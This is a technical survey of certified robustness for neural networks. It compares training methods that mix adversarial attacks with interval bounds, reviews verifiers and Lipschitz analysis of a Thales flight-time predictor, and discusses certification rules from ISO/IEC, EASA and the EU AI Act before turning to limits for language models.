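*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists published results for CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ perturbation radius of 2/255, COLT certified 60.5% of images and had an ordinary accuracy of 78.4%, while the best interval-trained network certified 56.2% and had an ordinary accuracy of 68.1%. At 8/255, COLT certified only 27.5%, compared with 35.0% for interval training. The comparison is rough because the figures come from papers that used different networks and verifiers.

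SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), attacks the input and then applies interval bounds to a small box around the result, λ times as wide as the full region. Suppose ε is 8 grey levels, λ is ¼, and the attack moves a pixel from 120 to 128. SABR shifts the centre of the box to 126 to keep the box within the limit, then follows the range from 124 to 128 through the network. A smaller box gives narrower intervals in later layers, so the network loses less useful cancellation. However, the worst perturbation may lie outside the box, so a low SABR loss does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier has to provide the certificate after training.

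De Palma and colleagues showed that an even simpler combination works. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average of the loss at the attacked image and the interval loss:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L(F(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y) + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

Training on the combined loss is adversarial training at α = 0 and interval training at α = 1. For values in between, the combined loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss. A low combined loss is weaker evidence of robustness than a low interval loss, because it guarantees only that the interval loss is at most $L_\alpha/\alpha$. At α = 0.01, the combined loss would have to fall below 0.007 to guarantee an interval loss below 0.69, the level that proves robustness.

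The best α depends heavily on ε. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, but around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. A 1% weight on the interval loss can still matter because that loss may be far larger than the attack loss. If the interval loss is 50 and the attack loss is 1, the weighted interval term makes up about a third of the total.

They also tried averaging the scores instead of the losses, and multiplying powers of the two losses. With careful tuning, both variants performed similarly to MTL-IBP and SABR. Being able to adjust the balance between attack and bound therefore seems to matter more than the formula used to combine them.

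De Palma and colleagues found that the networks with the best trade-offs were not the ones whose training loss best approximated the true worst-case loss. Yet a common rationale for such methods is that they approximate this loss better than an attack or a bound alone. The comparison used 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images and a close estimate of the worst-case loss from branch and bound. For the networks with the best trade-offs, the training loss was above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

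### Gains under equal tuning

Papers that propose a new method often quote older results without retuning the older methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) therefore reimplemented the main methods in *CTBENCH*, using one seven-layer convolutional network, and searched systematically for good settings for each. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales internal values during training. The table shows some of their results, including those for TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

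| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| | SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| | SABR | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
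| | PGD | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 26.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| | SABR | 30.6% | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| | PGD | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |

At the smaller radii, MTL-IBP has clearly higher ordinary and certified accuracy than interval training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gains 11.3 points of ordinary accuracy and 8.4 points of certified accuracy, and on TinyImageNet it gains 9.2 and 7.9 points. At 8/255, it gains 5.8 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.1 points of certified accuracy.

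Equal tuning also reduced the reported advantage of newer methods. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training left 8.2% more images uncertified than the best newer methods in the published results, but only 2.5% more in the new tests.

The gains probably shrink at large ε because the verifier contributes less to the proof. Mao and colleagues measured how closely interval bounds fit each network. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest bounds, so they depended on a strong verifier to finish the proof after training. Networks trained for larger ε had much tighter bounds. A larger region makes more units unstable, so branch and bound is less effective and the network has to be provable with simple bounds. The best mixture then gives the interval loss more weight, which makes the training resemble interval training.

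### Comparing whole ranges of settings

Even two equally tuned methods are hard to rank when one gives higher ordinary accuracy and the other higher certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore compare the methods' Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings at which neither accuracy can rise unless the other falls. On each benchmark, they ran an automatic search for these settings with 300 trials, then verified the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN.

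On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best networks all came from SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR generally gave the highest ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved on earlier published results by about two points in both ordinary and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, which uses no attack, gained almost six points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 over its best published result through better tuning alone.

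At radius 8/255, the combined front included networks trained with interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Among networks with high ordinary accuracy, interval training and CROWN-IBP, the two methods that don't use attacks, produced those with the most certified images. The differences were modest, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, which makes reported accuracies too high. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using a held-back fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every front was worse, although the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but the published percentages probably overestimate the share of new images a verifier could certify.

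### Learning from an adversarially trained network

An adversarially trained network can also act as a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* starts from the De Palma loss that averages scores and adds a penalty when the student's last hidden layer differs from the teacher's. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

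The same paper compares teachers and students that share a seven-layer design. The certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images because adversarially trained networks take so long to verify.

| CIFAR-10 limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
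| | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the student loses 2.6 points of accuracy under attack and becomes provably robust on nearly two thirds of the images. At 8/255, it loses 4.8 points of accuracy under attack and 23 points on unperturbed images.

These results also help explain the gap of about 35 points between the RobustBench record and SortNet's certified accuracy. With a small network and no extra images, adversarial training reaches only 41.6% accuracy under attack, about six points above the student's certified accuracy. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the larger networks and millions of generated images used for the RobustBench record.

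On TinyImageNet, the verifier certified 17.4% of images for the teacher. Mao and colleagues reported about 0% for their own PGD-trained network, but they tested only ten images. If the true share were 17.4%, ten random images would all fail certification about 15% of the time, so their result is weak evidence that the robustness of adversarially trained networks cannot be proved at this small radius.

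*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* instead trains the student's class probabilities on the attacked image to match the teacher's on the original, and keeps the interval loss as a separate term. In a common set-up, this raised the share of images certified by up to 5.4 percentage points compared with matching the hidden layers.

### Using bounds to resist attacks

Bounds can also improve adversarial training, in particular the single-step version, which is prone to sudden collapse. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) noticed in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that networks trained with more attack steps had lower interval losses. As ε grew, the interval loss rose for a single-step method that tends to collapse, but fell for PGD training with five or ten steps. They therefore tested whether adding the interval loss to single-step training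 would prevent the collapse.

Mao and colleagues added noise to MNIST images and counted the ReLU units that changed state. At ε = 0.1, about a third as many units changed state after interval training as after a strong form of adversarial training. This suggests that interval training makes the loss bend less inside the allowed region, so that one gradient step is a better guide to the point where the loss is highest.

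For the deep networks common in adversarial training, the two losses differ so much in size that a weighted average is awkward to tune. De Palma and colleagues mainly used Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the losses:

$$L_\alpha = L(F(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y)^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{interval}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

If the attack loss is 1 and the interval loss is 10¹⁵, a weighted average needs an α near 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the interval term from dominating, while Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of about 32. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) used α = 10⁻¹⁵ for MTL-IBP and 0.1 for Exp-IBP to reduce the interval loss of an 18-layer residual network.

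With suitable tuning, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse in common test set-ups. In some of them, it matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only single-step attacks. On shallower networks with longer training, plain interval training beat ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues also developed ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that imitates the interval loss and requires one extra pass through the network. It could also prevent the collapse.

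These successes depend on the set-up, and Durand limits the claim to "specific experimental settings". In Mao and colleagues' tests at 8/255, SABR had slightly higher attacked accuracy than PGD training, 36.1% against 35.9%. But EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.5% on the same network design. It also classified 79.0% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 52.7% for SABR. Someone who needs only attacked accuracy would therefore do better with a good adversarial method than with a certified one.

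### Attacking a smoothed classifier

The proof behind randomized smoothing holds for any base network, so engineers are free to train that network against attacks. SmoothAdv, which Salman, Li and colleagues published in 2019, attacks the vote rather than the base network. For each training image it draws $m$ samples of noise $\eta_i$ and uses PGD to look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big),$$

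where $p_y$ is the base network's probability for the correct class. It then trains the base network on the noisy copies of the perturbed image.

The loss depends on whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. If two copies assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Taking the logarithm first and then averaging gives 1.20, because the second copy has a very high loss. Much of an attack on that average would be directed at copies that are already wrong, although the vote is right whenever a majority of the copies are.

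On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. SmoothAdv raised these to 56% and 20%. The later diffusion-denoising systems certify more images than SmoothAdv at radius 0.5 but fewer at 3.0, so training against attacks remains useful at large radii.

A weak attack in SmoothAdv can make the certified radii smaller, but it cannot make a certificate false. The main drawback is the computation, because an attack with ten steps and eight noise samples needs 80 forward and backward passes through the network for every training image.

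### From attack to proof in a verifier

Modern verifiers use attacks too, usually in this order:

1. Run an attack. If it finds an adversarial example, the question is settled.
2. Compute cheap bounds, such as intervals or CROWN. If they prove the margin positive, the question is settled.
3. Try tighter and slower bounds.
4. Split the remaining cases with branch and bound until the program finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

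The 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues describes this sequence in the verifier NNV, which tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and finishes with an exact analysis where possible. The order affects how long a verifier takes but not whether its proofs are sound. Starting with the attack saves time because no bound, however tight, can prove a false property, and a slow method would use up its whole time limit in the attempt.

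Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for 2/255 misclassifies 2,118 of 10,000 test images without any perturbation. Attacks find adversarial examples for another 1,113, and the verifier proves 6,441 robust. Only 328 images remain undecided, but with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, they alone can take up to 91 hours.

Verifiers also run attacks during branch and bound. Splitting the region can help the attack by making it search parts that an ordinary attack might never reach. Mao and colleagues found that the attack inside their verifier was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on networks trained with certified methods.

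### Training on a verifier's counterexamples

A network can be retrained on the counterexamples a verifier finds. Bastani and colleagues did something similar in 2016 with a linear program, but it searched only part of the region around each image. A complete verifier covers the whole region, so repeated retraining and checking can end in a proof that no counterexamples remain there.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) used such a loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. They wanted to prove that a controlled system, such as a pendulum, settles at a target state. A standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles energy in that it is positive away from the target and decreases as the system moves. Their method works as follows:

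1. Train a controller and a network that represents the Lyapunov function on randomly chosen states.
2. Ask a solver for a state in a given region where the function violates one of the conditions.
3. If the solver finds any, add them to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no violation exists.

The loop may never stop, because correcting the function at one state can create a violation at another. If it does stop, the proof covers the whole region the solver searched, not just the states in the training data.

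The method is much less attractive for image classifiers. Counterexamples near training images do not prove anything about new images, and the verifier has to run again whenever the weights change. At ten seconds per image, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 139 hours. Adversarial training avoids this delay by using a fast attack instead of the verifier.

### More accuracy, more undecided images

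Methods that combine attacks and bounds tend to leave more images undecided as they become more accurate. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the undecided share, which is the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, is 0.1 points for interval training, 2.0 for SABR and 3.3 for MTL-IBP. For the students of adversarially trained teachers it averages 6.2 points, although with a different verifier and a shorter time limit. A network that relies less on simple bounds can be more accurate, but it is harder to verify.

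Longer verification has limited value here. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the same settings remained on the fronts. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend that researchers concentrate on networks that can be verified quickly instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images. Cutting the number of training trials did more harm, so most of the extra computation has to go into tuning. Besides α or λ, tuning has to set the ε used in training, the ε of the attack, and how quickly training introduces the bounds, and these settings affect one another.

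Combining several certified networks would not help much either. Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six methods at ε = 0.3, and 452 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate from any network. Practically every image would have had one if the networks' failures were independent. Even a perfect choice of network for each image would certify only 95.5% of the images, compared with 94.0% for the best single network.

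The Lipschitz-bounded SortNet certifies more CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 than any of the combinations discussed here. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, and proposes using adversarially trained teachers to train Lipschitz-bounded networks instead.

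## What is asked of a network in a system that must be certified?

When researchers certify an image, they prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated radius of that image. When an authority certifies an aircraft or a train, it makes a judgement about risk. It decides that the whole product, including its sensors, hardware, operators and permitted operating conditions, meets the rules for its intended use. Stroud (2026) illustrates such judgements with the annual test certificate of a British car, which records that the car passed an inspection and expires after about a year, but does not prove that the brakes will keep working until then.

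In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations explain why learned components fit existing certification practice badly. They name two main differences from ordinary software. Training involves chance, and data rather than instructions determine what the component does. An auditor can trace a line of conventional avionics code back to a written requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to one. The paper lists seven main challenges: robustness, verifiability, probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, explainability and data quality. Even a perfect robustness proof would therefore leave many of them unresolved.

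### A network that predicts flight times

One industrial model shows how engineers use heuristics and proofs together. *Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta et al., 2022) studies a network from the French company Thales, which employed three of the five researchers. The network predicts an aircraft's flight time from take-off to landing, which matters for managing air traffic flow. Of its 14 inputs, ten are numerical (speed, flight distance, departure delay, an initial estimate of the flight time, and the latitude, longitude and altitude of both airports) and four are categorical (departure time slot, arrival time slot, aircraft type and airline). The network has ten hidden layers of 30 ReLU units. The researchers trained it on 2.2 million records and tested it on about 740,000.

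The network predicts a time rather than a label, so there is no classification margin. The network is stable if a small change in the inputs changes the prediction only slightly, and its Lipschitz constant $L$ measures this directly.

Gupta and colleagues computed $L$ with LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. It compares the network's values at two inputs and writes Δ for each difference. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so a unit with input $z$ and output $a$ always satisfies $\Delta a\,(\Delta z - \Delta a) \ge 0$. LipSDP looks for the smallest $L$, together with weights $q_i \ge 0$, for which

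$$(\Delta F)^2 + \sum_i q_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i) \;\le\; L^2\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$$

holds for all possible changes. The sum can't be negative, so the inequality also holds without it, and $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Standard software can solve this problem for small networks.

The original paper also described a version with extra terms that link different units, to which Pauli and colleagues later gave a counterexample. Gupta and colleagues used the version with one weight per unit, which the mistake does not affect. Still, a safety argument has to rely on the theorem as corrected, because a published theorem can be wrong.

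### The Lipschitz star

An engineer can't tell from a single constant for all 14 inputs which of them matters. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute a partial constant $\theta_K$ for each group of inputs $K$, which bounds the change in the output when only the inputs in $K$ change. To calculate it, they scale changes to the other inputs by a factor $s$. At $s = 1$, the result is the global constant $L$. As $s$ approaches 0, the result approaches $\theta_K$.

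The researchers plot the Lipschitz constant for each single input on a chart with one axis per input, which they call a Lipschitz star. A long spike marks an input to which the prediction may be sensitive. For the Thales network, the most prominent spikes are for the flight distance and the initial estimate of the flight time, and the longitudes of the two airports also stand out. To explain these spikes, the researchers suggest that crews cannot freely speed up to make up for a longer route, and that longitude separates regions with different air traffic equipment.

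A spike's length does not measure risk by itself, because each input is scaled by its standard deviation in the data, and realistic errors can be much smaller or larger than that. An airport's longitude does not drift, so a long spike there may matter less than a shorter one for the departure delay. The longitude spike also represents moving the airport while the flight distance stays the same, which describes few real flights.

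For pairs of inputs, Gupta and colleagues measure how much worse the two are together than the more sensitive one alone:

$$c_{kl} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2 - 1}\left(\frac{\theta_{kl}}{\max(\theta_k, \theta_l)} - 1\right).$$

The score runs from about 0 to 1. Flight distance and the initial estimate score only 0.03, so their joint constant is about 1% above the larger of their individual constants. Speed and destination latitude score 0.23, which puts their joint constant about 10% above the larger individual one.

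The researchers also tried the method on a formula whose sensitivities they could calculate, $x_1 - x_2^2 + 100x_3$, with each input between −50 and 50. They trained one network normally and another with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

| Inputs that change | True sensitivity | Bound, ordinary network | Bound, spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
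| $x_1$ | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| $x_2$ | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| $x_3$ | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| All three | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes the network much more sensitive than the system it imitates. That is plausible, but the sensitivity figures are upper bounds, so part of the excess may come from the bounding method. The result for $x_2$ under spectral normalisation is easier to interpret. The true slope reaches 100 at the ends of the range, while the network's slope provably never exceeds 76.3. The proof of stability therefore also shows that the network is too flat there, and its normalised average error rose from 0.005 to 0.009.

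### What the two training methods changed

Spectral normalisation limits a network of $m$ layers to a target constant $L$ by keeping each layer's constant below $L^{1/m}$. The Thales network has 11 layers of weights, so a target of 20 would allow each layer about 1.31. For adversarial training, the researchers used the network's derivatives to compute a damaging perturbation of each training record, and added the perturbed records to the training set after every pass through the data. On the Thales data, they perturbed only the five most sensitive inputs.

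The table gives the Lipschitz constants and average errors for this network and for three small public data sets. The house price network has a second output, which the table leaves out.

| Data | $L$, ordinary | $L$, adversarial | $L$, spectral | Error, ordinary | Error, adversarial | Error, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.0070 | 0.0068 | 0.0066 |
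| Fuel consumption of cars | 2.75 | 1.84 | 0.76 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Boston house prices | 18.56 | 16.50 | 8.06 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.96 |
| Thales flight times | 45.46 | 34.26 | 16.62 | 496.4 s | 494.7 s | 478.9 s |

On the Thales network, spectral normalisation lowered the constant by 63% and the average error by 17 seconds. Adversarial training lowered the constant by 25% and the error by less than 2 seconds. These differences in error are small and could be due to chance, since there are no figures from repeated training runs, but there is no sign that making the network more stable reduced its accuracy.

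Gupta and colleagues call adversarial training less efficient than spectral normalisation. They compare the methods by the network's global Lipschitz constant, which favours spectral normalisation because it limits that constant directly. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity near the training data, whereas the global constant also covers inputs far from any real flight. A fairer test would also measure how far an attack can move each network's predictions.

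### Do safety engineers prefer proofs for good reason?

Gupta and colleagues say that industrial safety experts generally prefer mathematical proofs to attacks and heuristics because proofs let engineers design for stability from the start, which is more efficient than checking robustness afterwards with "a necessarily bounded effort". They cite no survey of safety experts, but software standards give the claim some support. ISO/IEC (2025) documentation for a draft on testing AI systems lists ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61508 for industrial electronics and EN 50128 for railways as standards that recommend formal verification.

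An attack's result depends on the effort spent, because the search can always stop too early. But a check on a finished network can be conclusive, and a property doesn't have to be built into the design to be proved. Verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems on finished networks. A constraint built into the design still needs checking, because faulty software can underestimate a layer's Lipschitz constant.

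Ducoffe (2024), who works at Airbus, describes a complete verification pipeline for networks that stand in for slower calculations, and reports a "stability accuracy" of only about 40% for current models. Problems found by this check after training have to be solved in the design, and the proposed remedies include limits on the weights, certified training, data augmentation and fewer inputs and outputs. The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing and evaluating AI-enabled systems, lists "Formal Methods for Augmentation" among its new approaches, a name that suggests an addition to testing rather than a replacement.

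A network designed to be provable may make more mistakes. The Thales results don't show this, but spectral normalisation raised the average error by 21% when predicting house prices. For image classifiers such as SortNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the loss of accuracy is far larger. The difference probably depends on how sharply the correct output changes with the input. Flight time changes gradually with distance, so a fairly flat function can predict it well. An image classifier has to distinguish which of thousands of possible changes matter.

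The requirement can also be too strict. Suppose the initial estimate is scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, which is 90 minutes. An accurate network then has to change its prediction by roughly 90 minutes per unit of that input. If a safety analysis allowed only 40 minutes per unit, no accurate network could meet that limit.

A second objection is that a global Lipschitz bound can be too loose to be useful. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a paper on faster ways to compute such bounds, compares methods on randomly generated networks. With 25 layers of 10 neurons, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 564,727, while the LipSDP bound is 26.2. With ten layers of 20 or 40 neurons, closer in size to the Thales network, the product is more than 40 times the LipSDP bound. An engineer who used only the product could reject a network that easily meets the requirement.

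Even the better bound, obtained with spectral normalisation, may be too weak for planners. Gupta and colleagues give the average error in seconds but not the scale of the output to which $L$ refers. If one unit were an hour, a constant of 16.62 would guarantee only that an input perturbation of size 0.01 moves the prediction by less than 10 minutes, and the average error is already 8 minutes. The guarantee for the ordinary network would be much weaker, at 27 minutes.

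Preferring proofs seems most justified for functions with few inputs and outputs that change gradually, where engineers can derive a sensitivity limit from the system's needs. Gupta and colleagues say that many industries already set such limits before development begins. For perception from images, the accuracy lost in obtaining a guarantee can outweigh its benefit.

### ISO/IEC 24029

The international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks does not require proof. Its first part, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, covers formal proofs, statistical tests on data, and empirical methods such as field trials and expert assessment. CEN-CENELEC published the European edition in 2023. A technical report provides information but sets no requirements, so an engineer can use this one to choose a method and explain the choice.

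The second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, "Methodology for the use of formal methods", is a full standard that explains how to select, apply and manage such methods. A company that claims to follow it has to prove something, but the standard does not oblige anyone to choose formal methods. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

In a draft third part, ISO/IEC define stability as the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified perturbations. This suits a classifier, whose label either changes or doesn't. The Thales network would be unstable by this definition at almost every input, because any useful prediction of flight time changes slightly with the distance. For outputs like this, engineers also have to specify how much change they accept.

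### Aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence in proportion to the risk. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its requirements as verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring, control of changes and checks on the data, all linked to the aircraft's or service's safety assessment. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified the model's robustness. It names no compulsory method and mentions robustness testing but not mathematical proof. In effect, EASA expects applicants to test the model and justify their choice of any further evidence.

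EASA sorts AI systems into four levels. Level 0 automates information handling without any link to decisions, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A flight-time predictor that advises traffic managers would probably count as Level 1. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2, including "learning assurance", which applies the discipline of aviation software development to data and training. In June 2026, EASA opened a proposed Issue 3 for ten weeks of comment. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

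Concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still being prepared. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to issue its responses in September. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, is to apply the general framework to each field of aviation. EASA's list of regulations for this work includes those on air traffic management and its ground equipment, so the new rules could apply to a system like the one from Thales.

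EASA also explains when a company has to qualify an AI-based tool, which means showing that the tool itself is trustworthy. Full and independent verification of the tool's output can make this unnecessary. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the company has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a robustness verifier might not need qualification if a separate program checks its proofs.

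### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backup systems, and protect it against attacks. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures against adversarial examples, which are mentioned explicitly in the article.

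The article does not mention ε, a norm or a mathematical proof. A provider has to justify why its system's level of robustness is appropriate, and Article 9 of the Act separately requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A certificate could support the justification, and so could attack results combined with a fallback system.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

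Aviation follows a separate route. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response, so a developer of aviation software will mainly deal with EASA's version of these requirements.

### One safety argument for a narrow function

Engineers usually present the evidence for an approval as an assurance case, which Stroud defines as evidence and arguments that support a claim. The claim is that people understand the system's risks and have reduced them to an acceptable level for its intended use. For a network that advises traffic managers on flight times, the case could contain these claims:

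| Claim | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are accurate enough for the flights in the declared range | Errors on representative test flights | Rare or new kinds of flight |
| Input errors up to a stated size cannot move a prediction by more than a stated time | Proof | Larger input errors, and whether the prediction was right |
| The deployed software behaves as the proof assumes | Attacks on that software, and bounds that include rounding | Faults the attacks miss |
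| The engineers had good reason to choose this training method | Comparison of heuristics on the same data | How stable the final network is |
| Staff can recognise and handle a bad prediction | Trials with users, and monitoring in operation | Situations outside the trials |

The first and last claims come from outside robustness research, but the case would fail without them. The heuristics support the case least, because they explain how the engineers arrived at the network, not how it behaves.

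Attacks and proofs can also bound the same quantity, with attacks giving a lower bound and proofs an upper bound. Suppose the proof shows that input errors of the stated size move the prediction by at most 10 minutes, and the strongest attack moves it by 3. If planners can tolerate 12 minutes, the proof shows that the network meets their limit. If they can tolerate only 2, the attack shows that it fails. If they can tolerate 5, it is still unknown whether the network meets the limit, and the engineers can compute a tighter bound for realistic flights, narrow the range of permitted inputs or retrain the network. After retraining, they have to repeat the proof and the attacks.

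A network that controls a vehicle also needs a claim about what happens over time, because each of its outputs affects its later inputs. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition for tools that verify such loops. One of its 12 problems concerns VerticalCAS, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system in which nine small networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The property to verify is that two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, which is a claim about the aircraft rather than the networks' scores.

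CORA, one of the four tools in the competition, first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it confirms the violation with a rigorous calculation, because a simulation can contain numerical errors. Otherwise it tries to prove that no violation can occur. For VerticalCAS, such a proof assumes that the pilot's aircraft keeps a constant horizontal speed, that the other aircraft flies a constant horizontal course, and that the pilot accelerates within set limits. Evidence for those assumptions has to come from flight data and trials with pilots.

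## What remains of each approach for very large networks and language models?

The Thales flight-time network is tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters and take text as input. Attacks are the easiest of the three approaches to apply to these models, because an attacker needs only gradients or answers to queries, and the computation per attack step grows only in proportion to the computation needed to run the model.

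Heuristics multiply the computation needed for training, by a factor of eleven for ten-step adversarial training. That is hard to manage over a language model's full training run, so researchers usually add adversarial training in a short final stage. More computation also has diminishing returns. According to Brau and colleagues, the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues implies that reaching the plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10 would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the 74% network needed.

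As networks get larger, the computation needed for a proof grows fastest for branch and bound, followed by voting and then Lipschitz certificates. The table gives some of the largest published examples of each kind of result.

| Kind of result | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Commercial language models | undisclosed |
| Adversarial training | Open language models such as Llama 3 | 8 billion |
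| Proof by a verifier | VGG16, on 18 problems | 138 million |
| Lipschitz certificate | LipNeXt, on ImageNet | 2 billion |
| Gaussian smoothing | Diffusion denoiser with an image classifier | 857 million |
| Certified prompt filter | Llama 2 | at least 7 billion |

Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, whereas LipNeXt gives a certificate for any input. Hu and colleagues report that their largest LipNeXt network takes 17.8 minutes for one pass through ImageNet on eight H100 graphics processors. An earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. The LipNeXt network has 23 times as many parameters but takes only 1.7 times as long. Part of the speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on rounding in the whole pipeline.

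Size alone therefore doesn't prevent a proof. But Hu and colleagues left out attention, the central component of language models, because its sensitivity is hard to control.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. An attention layer then replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens. If each token is a single number $x_i$, a simple version is

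$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

In dot-product self-attention, the weights depend on products of the inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. At $x_i = 0$, all $N$ tokens get equal weight, and the slope of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $1/N$ plus $a$ times the variance of the tokens. The variance is unbounded, so the slope is too.

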